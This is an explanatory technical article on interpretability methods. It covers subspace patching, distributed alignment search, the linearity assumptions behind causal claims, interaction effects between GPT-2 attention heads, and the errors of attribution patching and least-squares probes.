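# Linearity assumptions in causal interventions on hidden representations: when subspace patching is justified and when it is not

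## What a subspace patch does to a hidden state

Subspace patching is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into steps a person can follow. An experimenter runs the network on one input, overwrites part of its internal activity with values from a run on another input, and records how the output changes. The overwritten part is a linear subspace, meaning a chosen set of directions in the space of possible internal activity. Using the result to draw conclusions about how the network itself produces its output requires assumptions about linearity that do not hold in every network.

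Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. This vector is the hidden state, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. The model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last token to score every possible next token.

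Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and stores the hidden state at some site. The experimenter then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, replacing the state the model would have computed at that site with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the state at that site matters for recalling where a landmark is. The Colosseum sentence is the base, whose run the experimenter edits, and the Eiffel Tower sentence is the source, which supplies the stored state. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention or activation patching, and it is whole-state patching when it replaces the entire hidden state.

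Whole-state patching transfers everything a hidden state encodes. The Eiffel Tower state may encode the city, the country, the fact that the subject is a tower, and a good deal about the sentence's grammar. To test a claim about the city alone, the experimenter has to transfer only the information about the city.

### The patch, worked by hand

Suppose the city occupies a few directions in the space of hidden states. Let the columns of a matrix $P$ be $k$ directions of length one, all perpendicular to each other. Then $P^\top h$ lists the coordinates of a state $h$ along those directions, and $PP^\top h$ is the portion of the state that lies in the subspace they span. With $h_b$ for the base state and $h_s$ for the source state, the subspace patch is

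$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_b + PP^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

The patch subtracts the base state from the source state, keeps only the part of the difference inside the subspace, and adds that part to the base. The part of the base state perpendicular to the subspace, the remainder, does not change. If $k$ equals the number of activations in the state, the formula reduces to whole-state patching.

Suppose hidden states have only two activations, the base state is (1, 2), the source state is (3, 1), and the subspace is spanned by (0.6, 0.8). The base has coordinate 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along that direction, and the source has 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The difference is 0.4, so the patch adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32) to the base and yields (1.24, 2.32).

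| State | Activations | Coordinate along (0.6, 0.8) | Coordinate along (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Source | (3, 1) | 2.6 | −1.8 |
| Patched | (1.24, 2.32) | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The right-hand columns show the same three states on rotated axes, where the patch replaces the base's first coordinate with the source's and leaves the second unchanged. In the original activations, neither entry of the patched state matches the base or the source, and the patched state does not lie on the straight line between them. The network might not compute this state for any input.

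We can also write the patch by rotating both states, replacing some coordinates of $h_b$ with those of $h_s$, and rotating back. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as $R^\top[(I-\Pi)Rh_b + \Pi Rh_s]$, where $R$ is the rotation and $\Pi$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. Since $R^\top \Pi R = PP^\top$, the two formulas are equivalent.

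### Matching a network to an algorithm

A changed output means little unless the experimenter has predicted what the change should be. In causal abstraction, the theory behind most of this work, the prediction comes from a high-level causal model, which is a small algorithm with named intermediate variables. The experimenter checks whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm.

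A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, then adds the third to that intermediate sum. On the base input [1, 3, 5], the intermediate sum is 4 and the answer is 9. On the source input [4, 5, 6], they are 9 and 15. If the source's intermediate sum replaces the base's, the hypothesized algorithm returns 9 + 5 = 14. To test the hypothesis, we copy the hidden state that supposedly holds this sum from the source run into the base run. An answer of 14 is evidence for the hypothesis, because the obvious alternatives would give different answers. The network would return 10 if the state held only the third input, 15 if it held everything, and 9 if it had no role.

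A result from one pair of inputs is weak evidence that a network implements a high-level variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the full requirement. For every input and every intervention, intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. When this holds, the network implements the variable, in the sense that some part of its state affects later computation as the variable does in the algorithm. This condition is stronger than getting the answers right, because a network can add correctly without having any internal quantity that behaves like the sum of the first two numbers.

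Which part of the state the experimenter swaps matters a great deal, as a tiny network from the same paper shows. The network computes logical "and" on two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false). It rotates the pair by 20 degrees to get two activations, and outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, the hidden states are about (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). If the first activation stood for the first input, copying it from the source to the base should turn the base into (true, true) and the output into "true". But the swap gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

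The hypothesis was fine, but the patch used the wrong axes. Undoing the 20-degree rotation turns the states into (0, 1) and (1, 1), with one input in each coordinate. If we swap the first coordinate there and then rotate back, the network outputs "true".

### Learning the rotation

In a real model, nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in that paper, learns it from examples. The experimenter chooses the layer and position, the number of dimensions for each variable, and the high-level model. Each training example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, and the output that the high-level model gives when the variable takes its value from the source. DAS rotates the hidden states, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to reduce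 the cross-entropy loss between the network's output and the high-level model's. The network's weights stay frozen, so training changes only the choice of subspace.

The experimenter has to guess the number of dimensions or find it by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes that choice with Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the boundaries between subspaces along with the rotation, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

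The usual score for the result is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Run the patch on many combinations of base and source, count a success whenever the network's output matches the counterfactual output of the high-level model, and divide by the number of runs. With one source per run and $N$ possible inputs there are $N^2$ combinations:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,s} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{patched network output}(b,s) = \text{algorithm's counterfactual output}(b,s)\,\right]$$

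The "and" network's four inputs make sixteen pairs, few enough to check by hand. Swapping the rotated coordinate succeeds on all sixteen. Swapping the raw first activation succeeds on fifteen and fails only on the pair above. A patch that did nothing would succeed on twelve, because in most pairs the swap should not change the answer. An IIA figure is hard to interpret without knowing what a patch that does nothing would score on the same pairs.

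The first serious test in the DAS paper used a small feed-forward network trained on hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or both pairs differ. The natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. In a network with 16 units per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 at the first layer with an intervention size of eight, and 0.88 with a size of one. These are the best of three training runs, scored on the training data. Searching through groups of individual neurons reached at most 0.60. The researchers then checked whether the subspace for the left pair's equality merely stored the two objects for later comparison. They found no part of it that held the first object's identity, as IIA there stayed around 0.5, which is chance.

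The second test used the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. DAS again found a subspace with perfect IIA, for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second. Unlike the subspace in the first test, this one split into two parts, one for the identity of each word. Perfect IIA was therefore compatible with a network that had computed a relation and with one that had only stored the information needed to compute it.

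### Why linear subspaces

DAS can find a variable only if some rotation of the state separates it from everything else. The usual reason to expect this is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues credit this wording, from a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, with making the phrase popular. In their survey, they counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

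*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The subspace version says that the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the one from "man" to "woman". The measurement version says that a linear probe (a trained weighted sum of the activations) can predict from the hidden state whether the next word will be English or French. The intervention version says that adding a fixed vector to the state switches the output from English to French and changes nothing else. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

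Park and colleagues prove that the three readings fit together for the state $\lambda$ just before the output, in a model that scores each word $y$ by the inner product $\lambda^\top\gamma(y)$, where $\gamma(y)$ is the word's own vector. If $\bar\gamma$ is the shared direction from male to female words, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" is a positive multiple of $\lambda^\top\bar\gamma$, so a linear probe can read the concept. Adding a suitable second vector to $\lambda$ then raises the probability of the female word without affecting the choice between English and French. These results depend on having only an inner product and a normalisation between the state and the output. A middle layer is followed by many nonlinear steps, and Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems do not cover that case.

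The distinction between decoding and intervention is important for patching. Lee and colleagues use "representation formation" for the claim that some linear function of the state predicts the feature to within a stated error, and "representation use" for the claim that changing that representation produces the corresponding change in the output. A successful probe supports only the claim of formation, since a state can contain information that no later layer uses. Lee and colleagues want every claim of either kind to specify the model, layer, feature and data. The choice of feature can greatly affect probe accuracy. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white pieces reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99 percent when researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours".

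The linear representation hypothesis made subspaces the usual unit of intervention, partly because a whole state mixes many variables and a single neuron often helps represent several. If features are directions, a subspace is the right unit to swap, and Makelov and colleagues cite the hypothesis as the motive for moving from whole components to subspaces. They also found that such a patch can work through a dormant pathway, which natural inputs leave inactive. The hypothesis doesn't require each feature to have only one dimension. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that the more fundamental property is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, which multidimensional features can also do.

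Convenience was another reason to use rotations, which are easy to invert and train. Geiger and colleagues noted in the DAS paper that their definitions would also work with invertible nonlinear maps, though an efficient implementation would be harder. *Causal Abstraction*, a later theory paper by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), is more guarded about the hypothesis itself, stating that rotations should be enough if it is correct, but that some features will need nonlinear maps if it is not.

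### Three assumptions

The patching formula returns a state for any network and any choice of $P$. Treating the output as evidence about a variable can involve up to three further assumptions, which are worth distinguishing.

*Linear encoding* is the assumption that a hidden state's coordinates in one linear subspace determine the variable's value, and that the subspace is the same for all inputs. If the subspace is one-dimensional, for example, a state's position along one fixed line determines the value.

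A subspace patch combines the source state's coordinates in the subspace with the rest of the base state. *Free recombination* is the assumption that the network processes the result as it would a natural state. For example, if natural states filled a rectangle, combining one point's horizontal position with another's height would always give a point inside it, but if they formed a ring, the combined point could fall in the empty middle.

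*Linear response* is the assumption that the output changes in proportion to the edit and that the effects of separate edits add up. On a spring scale, for example, twice the flour moves the needle twice as far, and flour and sugar together move it by the sum of the distances each would move it alone.

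## Which causal claims assume linearity

A subspace patch uses a linear formula to build the patched state, but that state then passes through all the remaining layers, nonlinearities included, so the patch does not approximate the network. If a patch raises the score for "Paris" by 2.3, then putting that vector at that site on that input raises the score by 2.3, however nonlinear the network is. Reporting this increase requires none of the three assumptions, which enter only when someone interprets it.

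A network's nonlinearity does not by itself invalidate a patching result. But even when the result is measured exactly, the explanation built on it can be wrong. The assumptions an explanation needs depend on how strong its claims are.

### Five claims

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Claims on the bottom rung, association, are about whether a hidden state predicts that the model will refuse a request. Claims on the next rung, intervention, are about whether changing the state changes how often the model refuses. Claims on the top rung, counterfactual, are about whether changing the state would have made the model refuse a particular request. Probes provide evidence of association and patches provide evidence about interventions, but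 evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. The count depends on how they coded verbs such as "encodes", which can be read counterfactually, and they acknowledge that such verbs may just be a convention of the field.

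I̶n̶ one respect the ladder fits patching badly.

Because a network is software, an experimenter can usually find out what a model would have output under an untried intervention by rerunning the same prompt with the edit, although claims of this kind have been described as largely unverifiable. The rerun cannot establish whether the edited coordinates represent the concept named in the claim, and the three assumptions matter for that question.

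The weakest causal claim is that a given edit changes the output. This claim doesn't assume linearity, and we can test it by running the same input with and without the edit. Estimating the average effect over many inputs requires a representative sample, but it doesn't assume linearity either.

The claim that a site carries the input's effect also doesn't assume linearity. The experimenter swaps the site's whole state, so the result doesn't depend on knowing how that state encodes information. Geiger and colleagues define the total effect as the change in output when the entire input switches from base to source, and the indirect effect as the change when only the state at the site switches. If the two are equal for every pair of inputs, the site is a complete mediator.

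Dividing an effect into shares assumes a linear response. If the patch reproduces 60 percent of the total effect, we can attribute the other 40 percent to other routes only if the effects of the routes add up. Otherwise, patching everything except the site might reproduce 10 percent of the effect, or 90 percent.

The claim that a subspace encodes a variable assumes linear encoding, more or less by definition. When the evidence comes from patching, the claim also assumes free recombination, because patching the right subspace can fail if later layers process the mixed state incorrectly. A natural check is to patch new pairs whose remainders differ from those used to find the subspace, and to compare the result with a whole-state patch and a nonlinear alternative. Joshi and colleagues make a related point about steering, where an experimenter adds a fixed vector to the state. A vector that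 reliably produces refusals can be used to control refusal, but it may mix several concepts or work by a shortcut.

Linear response is not needed here. The "and" network from the previous section is very nonlinear, since it outputs "true" only above a threshold, yet swapping its rotated coordinate succeeded on all sixteen pairs.

The claim that the network uses that encoding is about how it processes natural, unpatched inputs. This claim requires both linear encoding and free recombination, but it depends more on free recombination, since a patch can change the output through a dormant pathway. Joshi and colleagues add that a patch can show that a component is sufficient to shift the output, but this does not make the component necessary, because other routes may have the same effect. They endorse both restoring a component in a run where the behaviour is absent and corrupting it in a run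 where the behaviour is present.

The final claim is that *the effects of parts can be ranked or summed*. Sorting measured effects requires no assumptions if each effect is listed with the run its patch started from. "Head A matters more than head B" omits the run, so it assumes that the order would stay the same if the rest of the network changed. Summing the effects assumes that the network responds linearly.

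| Claim | Assumptions it needs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| This edit changes the output | None | Run the same input with and without the edit |
| This site carries the input's effect | None for the whole effect; linear response for a percentage share | Compare a whole-state patch with switching the entire input |
| This subspace encodes the variable | Linear encoding; free recombination too if the evidence is a patch | Patch new pairs with different remainders; compare with the whole state and a nonlinear rival |
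| The network uses that encoding | Linear encoding and free recombination | Look for dormant pathways and unnatural states; test whether corrupting the subspace does damage |
| The effects of parts can be ranked or summed | Linear response, plus whatever the claim about each part needs | Scale the edits; patch parts jointly and separately; repeat the ranking from the other run |

### When separate effects do not add up

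Suppose a network outputs ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. When *a* and *b* are both 0, the output is 0. Changing either one alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, but changing both raises it to 1, so the joint effect is not the sum of the separate effects. The effect of *a* also depends on *b*, since changing *a* from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 when *b* is already 1.

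Linear encoding holds in this network because *a* and *b* each have their own axis. Free recombination also holds if all four combinations occur as natural inputs. Only linear response fails, so how much *a* matters depends on the value of *b*.

Additivity is also a stronger condition than modularity, which causal abstraction requires of interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain modularity roughly as being able to perform one intervention without disturbing the results of others, so that edits to two different variables can be made in either order. The ReLU network meets that condition, since its output ends at 1 whether *a* or *b* is set first.

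### Interaction effects in activation patching

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) works out how non-additivity affects ordinary activation patching. It pairs a clean prompt $c$, on which the model performs the task, with a corrupted prompt $d$, which changes the relevant information. The output is $Y(x, m)$ when the network runs on prompt $x$ with one component's activation set to its value on prompt $m$.

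An experimenter can start from the clean run and corrupt the component. The resulting drop is what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect (NIE):

$$\text{NIE} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,d)$$

Or the experimenter can start from the corrupted run and restore the component, which gives the pure indirect effect (PIE):

$$\text{PIE} = Y(d,c) - Y(d,d)$$

The difference between them is the interaction effect (INT):

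$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,d) - Y(d,c) + Y(d,d)$$

INT measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the network is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. In the ReLU network, with *a* as the component and *b* as everything else, the PIE is 0, the NIE is 1 and INT is 1.

The missing 40 percent above need not belong to the other routes, because it can include interaction. From the same four outputs, define the pure direct effect as $\text{PDE} = Y(c,d) - Y(d,d)$, the effect of switching everything except the component. The total effect is then PIE + PDE + INT. In the ReLU network, both pure effects are 0, so the total effect is entirely interaction.

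Transformers invite such interactions because each component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and the rest of the sum bypasses the component. Later layers then process the two together. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass, and $\Psi$ the function from the stream to the output. Starting from the corrupted stream $z$, move the component a fraction $s$ of the way to its clean value and the bypass a fraction $t$:

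$$g(s,t) = \Psi(z + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)$$

The four outputs are the values of $g$ at the corners of the unit square, so INT is $g(1,1) - g(0,1) - g(1,0) + g(0,0)$. For a smooth $\Psi$, that equals the integral of the mixed second derivative of $g$ over the square, and hence

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the region between the four states. INT is zero if the component or the bypass doesn't change between the prompts, or if their effects on the output separate into a sum. Otherwise its size depends on how far both move and how curved the later layers are.

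This algebra also applies when $M$ is only part of a component. For a subspace patch, $M$ is the coordinates in the subspace, and the rest of the component belongs to the bypass.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Pearl gave the name "natural indirect effect" to the quantity they call the PIE. Both numbers are exact but measure different effects, so neither should be treated as a contaminated version of the other.

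### What the interactions look like in GPT-2

The choice of question can reverse a ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The task was indirect object identification, where the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The metric was the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. Earlier researchers had mapped a circuit of 26 heads for this task and worked out their roles. The new study used 1,000 prompt pairs, and its corrupted prompts replaced all the names so that none repeated.

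| Head | Role in the circuit | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the right name to the output | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the right name to the output | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Suppresses the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps to detect the repetition | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |

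Restoring head 9 of layer 9 in a corrupted run helps more than restoring any other head, yet corrupting it in a clean run does little damage. Restoring head 6 of the same layer helps, but so does corrupting it. Restoring the suppressing head in layer 8 on its own doesn't help, but corrupting it in a clean run does more damage than corrupting any other head. A researcher who ran only one kind of patch would miss either the name-copying heads or the heads that support them.

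The effects of corrupting groups of heads also don't add up linearly. Corrupting the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is corrupted.

Interpreting a given interaction is harder. A negative INT suggests redundancy, where other heads take over if one fails. But of the four backup heads that most resemble the name-copying heads, three had a negative INT and still had nearly the same effect whether or not the experimenters had corrupted the name-copying heads. The averages also hide a lot of variation across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the PIE was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

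The amount of interaction depends on the prompts as well as the network. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the rankings by NIE and PIE had a correlation of 0.919. When all names were replaced, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. On a subject–verb agreement task, where the prompts differ in a single word, the correlation was 0.996. Linear response can therefore approximate the effect of a small edit well but that of a large edit poorly in the same model.

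The assumption also holds unusually well in some of the networks that researchers use to test their methods. Tracr compiles a program directly into transformer weights, so researchers know the right answer in advance. It gives each program variable its own orthogonal subspace, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than 0.00001 for any component and input pair. Good performance on those networks therefore doesn't show that a method can handle the interactions found in trained ones.

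### Testing linear response by scaling

A simple test is to apply the patch in fractions. Replace the full edit with

$$h_t = h_b + t\,PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

and increase $t$ from 0 to 1. Under linear response, the change in output is a straight line in $t$. When the researchers behind *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) did this for one connection between components, they got a concave curve, with the early part of the edit having a larger effect than the later part.

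Steering experiments offer similar evidence, since they vary the strength of an added vector. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered models towards calling a different external tool. Accuracy rose sharply over a narrow range of strengths. The eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters reached high accuracy between strengths 0.5 and 1.0, and stronger edits did not reduce it. Most smaller models needed stronger edits, and steering had no effect on the smallest Gemma 3 model at any strength tested. The curves are rough because each point uses only 20 pairs.

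A sharp rise in accuracy is weak evidence against a linear response. Accuracy depends only on which option scores highest, so it jumps when one option's score passes the highest competing score, even if that score rises linearly. Probabilities also respond nonlinearly, because the final step that converts scores into probabilities is nonlinear. Plotting the scores themselves is a better test of linearity.

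Passing the scaling test does not establish additivity. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a network that multiplies two copies of its input, much as attention multiplies quantities that the model has computed separately. If both copies are 2, the output is 4. Adding 1 to either copy alone raises the output by 2, and this effect grows in proportion to the size of the change. But adding 1 to both copies raises the output to 9, an increase of 5, while the separate effects sum to only 4.

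### Testing joint patches against separate ones

To test additivity, we have to patch parts together and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports this comparison for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, using ablation to remove each head's normal contribution. For the three main name-copying heads, the separate effects summed to 0.30 and the joint effect was 0.28, which looks additive. With the backup heads included, making eleven heads, the separate effects summed to 0.67 but the joint effect was 1.30. The effects of a random set of the same size were roughly additive.

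Additivity within a set of components does not rule out interactions with components outside it. The three heads pass the additivity test because the backups are still in place to compensate for all of them, which keeps both the individual effects and their total small.

Feed-forward blocks can interact in this way too, as well as attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year than the first. Ablating one early feed-forward block lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 expected from adding the two separate effects.

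In other cases, adding up the separate effects predicts the combined effect reasonably well. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies contextual entrainment, the tendency of language models to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. The researchers divided a circuit into a global part, a part specific to a family of cases and a part specific to one subtype, then ablated them in different combinations. A regression that added up the effects explained 57.2 percent of the variance, and including every interaction raised this to 57.8 percent. The effects are therefore close to additive overall, though both regressions leave over 40 percent of the variance unexplained. Some interactions are still noticeable. In the fitted model, ablating the global and family parts together has an effect about 13 percent larger than the sum of their separate effects.

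The number of possible joint tests grows quickly with the number of parts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching a set equals the sum of the individual effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more parts. The 26 heads of the circuit have 325 pairwise interaction terms and about 67 million interaction terms in total. That is too many to measure, so in practice researchers test the particular sum that their argument relies on.

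### Comparing gradient estimates with real patches

Even separate patches are costly when a model has thousands of components, because each one needs its own run. Attribution patching avoids this by assuming linear response from the start. It computes the gradient of the output score $M$ with respect to every activation in a single backward pass, then estimates the effect of changing an activation $a$ by $\delta$ as

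$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

This is the slope at the starting point multiplied by the size of the step. A real patch measures $\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. For a smooth network the error is

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the starting point. Comparing the estimate with the real patch is thus another test of linear response along that edit. A large gap discredits the estimate and leaves the real patch untouched.

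The gap between the two scores is often large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* compared them across connections in a network and found that they shared only 27 percent of their variance, and that the estimates tended to be about twice as large as they should have been. The method still did well at finding circuits, so it can help pick out which connections to test even when it estimates the size of their effects poorly. *AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons the estimate misses important components. Attention can saturate, so that a small change has no effect while a full patch has a big one, and positive and negative effects can cancel in the gradient.

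Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with real patches on fourteen combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of real effects, depending on the combination. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 20 percent on indirect object identification and 53 percent on factual recall. In one GPT-2 example, attribution patching underestimated a head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while real patching ranked it 7th.

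Most of the error came from the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Looking at a component in isolation therefore gives little idea of whether its effect on the output is linear.

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, in several smaller steps if necessary. For GPT-2 on the indirect object task, this reduced the error from 18 percent to 12 percent with one step and to 3 percent with five. For Llama-3.1-8B on factual recall, five steps reduced it only from 53 percent to 49 percent. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on the indirect object task, a single step overshot and raised the error from 22 percent to 47 percent. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead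 uses a small number of real patches to correct the remaining estimates.

Estimating individual effects more accurately still does not justify adding them. Zhang and Wang point out that patching components jointly adds a term $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$ for each pair, which their correction leaves out. In the ReLU network, the sum is wrong even though the individual estimates are exact. At *a* = *b* = 1, the gradient correctly predicts that setting either input alone to 0 will lower the output by 1. It also predicts that setting both to 0 will lower the output by 2, but the true drop is 1.

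## Fitting the subspace and comparing it with the whole state

The formulas so far take the subspace as given, but in practice a researcher has to choose it, and the common methods use very different criteria. Most fit the subspace using only hidden states, without running a patch, whereas DAS trains it on the patch's result. A large patching effect is more informative when the subspace was not trained to produce one.

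### Ways to choose a direction

Suppose we want to find the direction that encodes grammatical number in a model that should continue "The senators" with "have" and "The senator" with "has". We collect the hidden states at one site for many singular and plural sentences. The simplest method, the difference of means, subtracts the average singular state from the average plural one. We can also train a linear probe to predict number and use its weight vector as the direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't use the labels. It finds the direction along which the states vary most, which helps only if number is what varies most in those sentences.

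| Method | What it optimises | Runs the patch while fitting? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Nothing; it subtracts two averages | No |
| Linear probe | Prediction of the variable from the state | No |
| PCA | Variance of the states along the direction | No |
| DAS | Match between the patched output and the hypothesis | Yes |

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) classifies the methods by how their objectives depend on the patch's effect. This separates the probe from DAS, which textbooks would group together because both learn from labels. The objectives of the first three methods don't depend on the effect. DAS with its usual cross-entropy loss is "effect-seeking", meaning that the loss keeps falling as the effect grows. A "target-aimed" objective penalises effects larger or smaller than a chosen size.

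### A direction that decodes well and does nothing

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) showed that whether a probe's direction also works for editing can depend on a detail of how the researcher fits the probe.

To score an edit, they needed a network whose correct output after the edit they could calculate. They used a small transformer that other researchers had trained on strings from a hidden Markov model called Mess3. This process moves at random among three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal predictor sees only the symbols, so it maintains a belief, which is a probability for each of the three states. The belief determines the probability of every possible next symbol. If an edit should move the belief to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), we can calculate what the transformer should output. The intervention loss is the squared distance between that answer and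 the actual output.

The second testbed was Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". The researchers copied one person's coordinate along a single direction into another person's hidden state, at the last token of the name in layer 8. They computed the average decade implied by the model's probabilities for the next digit. Here the intervention loss is the squared distance between that average and the source person's true decade.

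On each testbed, they compared directions found by three methods. An ordinary least squares (OLS) probe minimises the squared error of its predictions. A ridge probe minimises the same error plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. DAS optimises the result of the patch directly. On Mess3, where the belief has two degrees of freedom, each method yields a plane instead of a direction.

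| Testbed | Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance of states along it | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | OLS probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
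| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The OLS probe predicts best on both testbeds but is useless for editing. On Llama, editing with it gives a loss of 13.7, the same as with no edit.

The reason is old statistics. Express the hidden states in their principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other. The probe's weight on a component is then

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

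where cov is the component's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of examples. OLS has $\lambda = 0$, so it divides by the variance alone. Suppose that one component has variance 4 and covariance 1, and that another barely varies, with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. OLS gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the component that barely moves. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights become about 0.25 and 0.10.

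On Mess3, a single component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5 percent of the OLS probe's squared weight. On Llama, the weight was spread across more components, so components with no effect alone might have one in combination. But DAS, run inside the span of the 100 components with the most weight, found no direction that moved the output.

Testing the probe on held-out data only sometimes reveals the problem. On Llama, the OLS probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on held-out ones, while the ridge probe's barely changed. On Mess3, the OLS probe's held-out error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, yet intervening along the OLS probe's direction had no effect.

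As $\lambda$ grew, the intervention loss fell and then rose again, so Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and keeping the one that works best in interventions. They chose their own ridge probes this way, but they used patching results only to select among about a dozen candidates, each fitted to prediction alone. The ridge probe also does not simply follow variance. On Llama, it largely ignored the top principal component, whose variance was about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction.

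The evidence comes from one toy transformer and one language model, and it covers only probes for continuous quantities, whereas most probes are classifiers. Even the best direction on Llama only about halved the loss. The theory explains why OLS goes wrong but doesn't guarantee that ridge finds what the network uses. The case for ridge rests largely on its agreement with DAS, which has its own bias.

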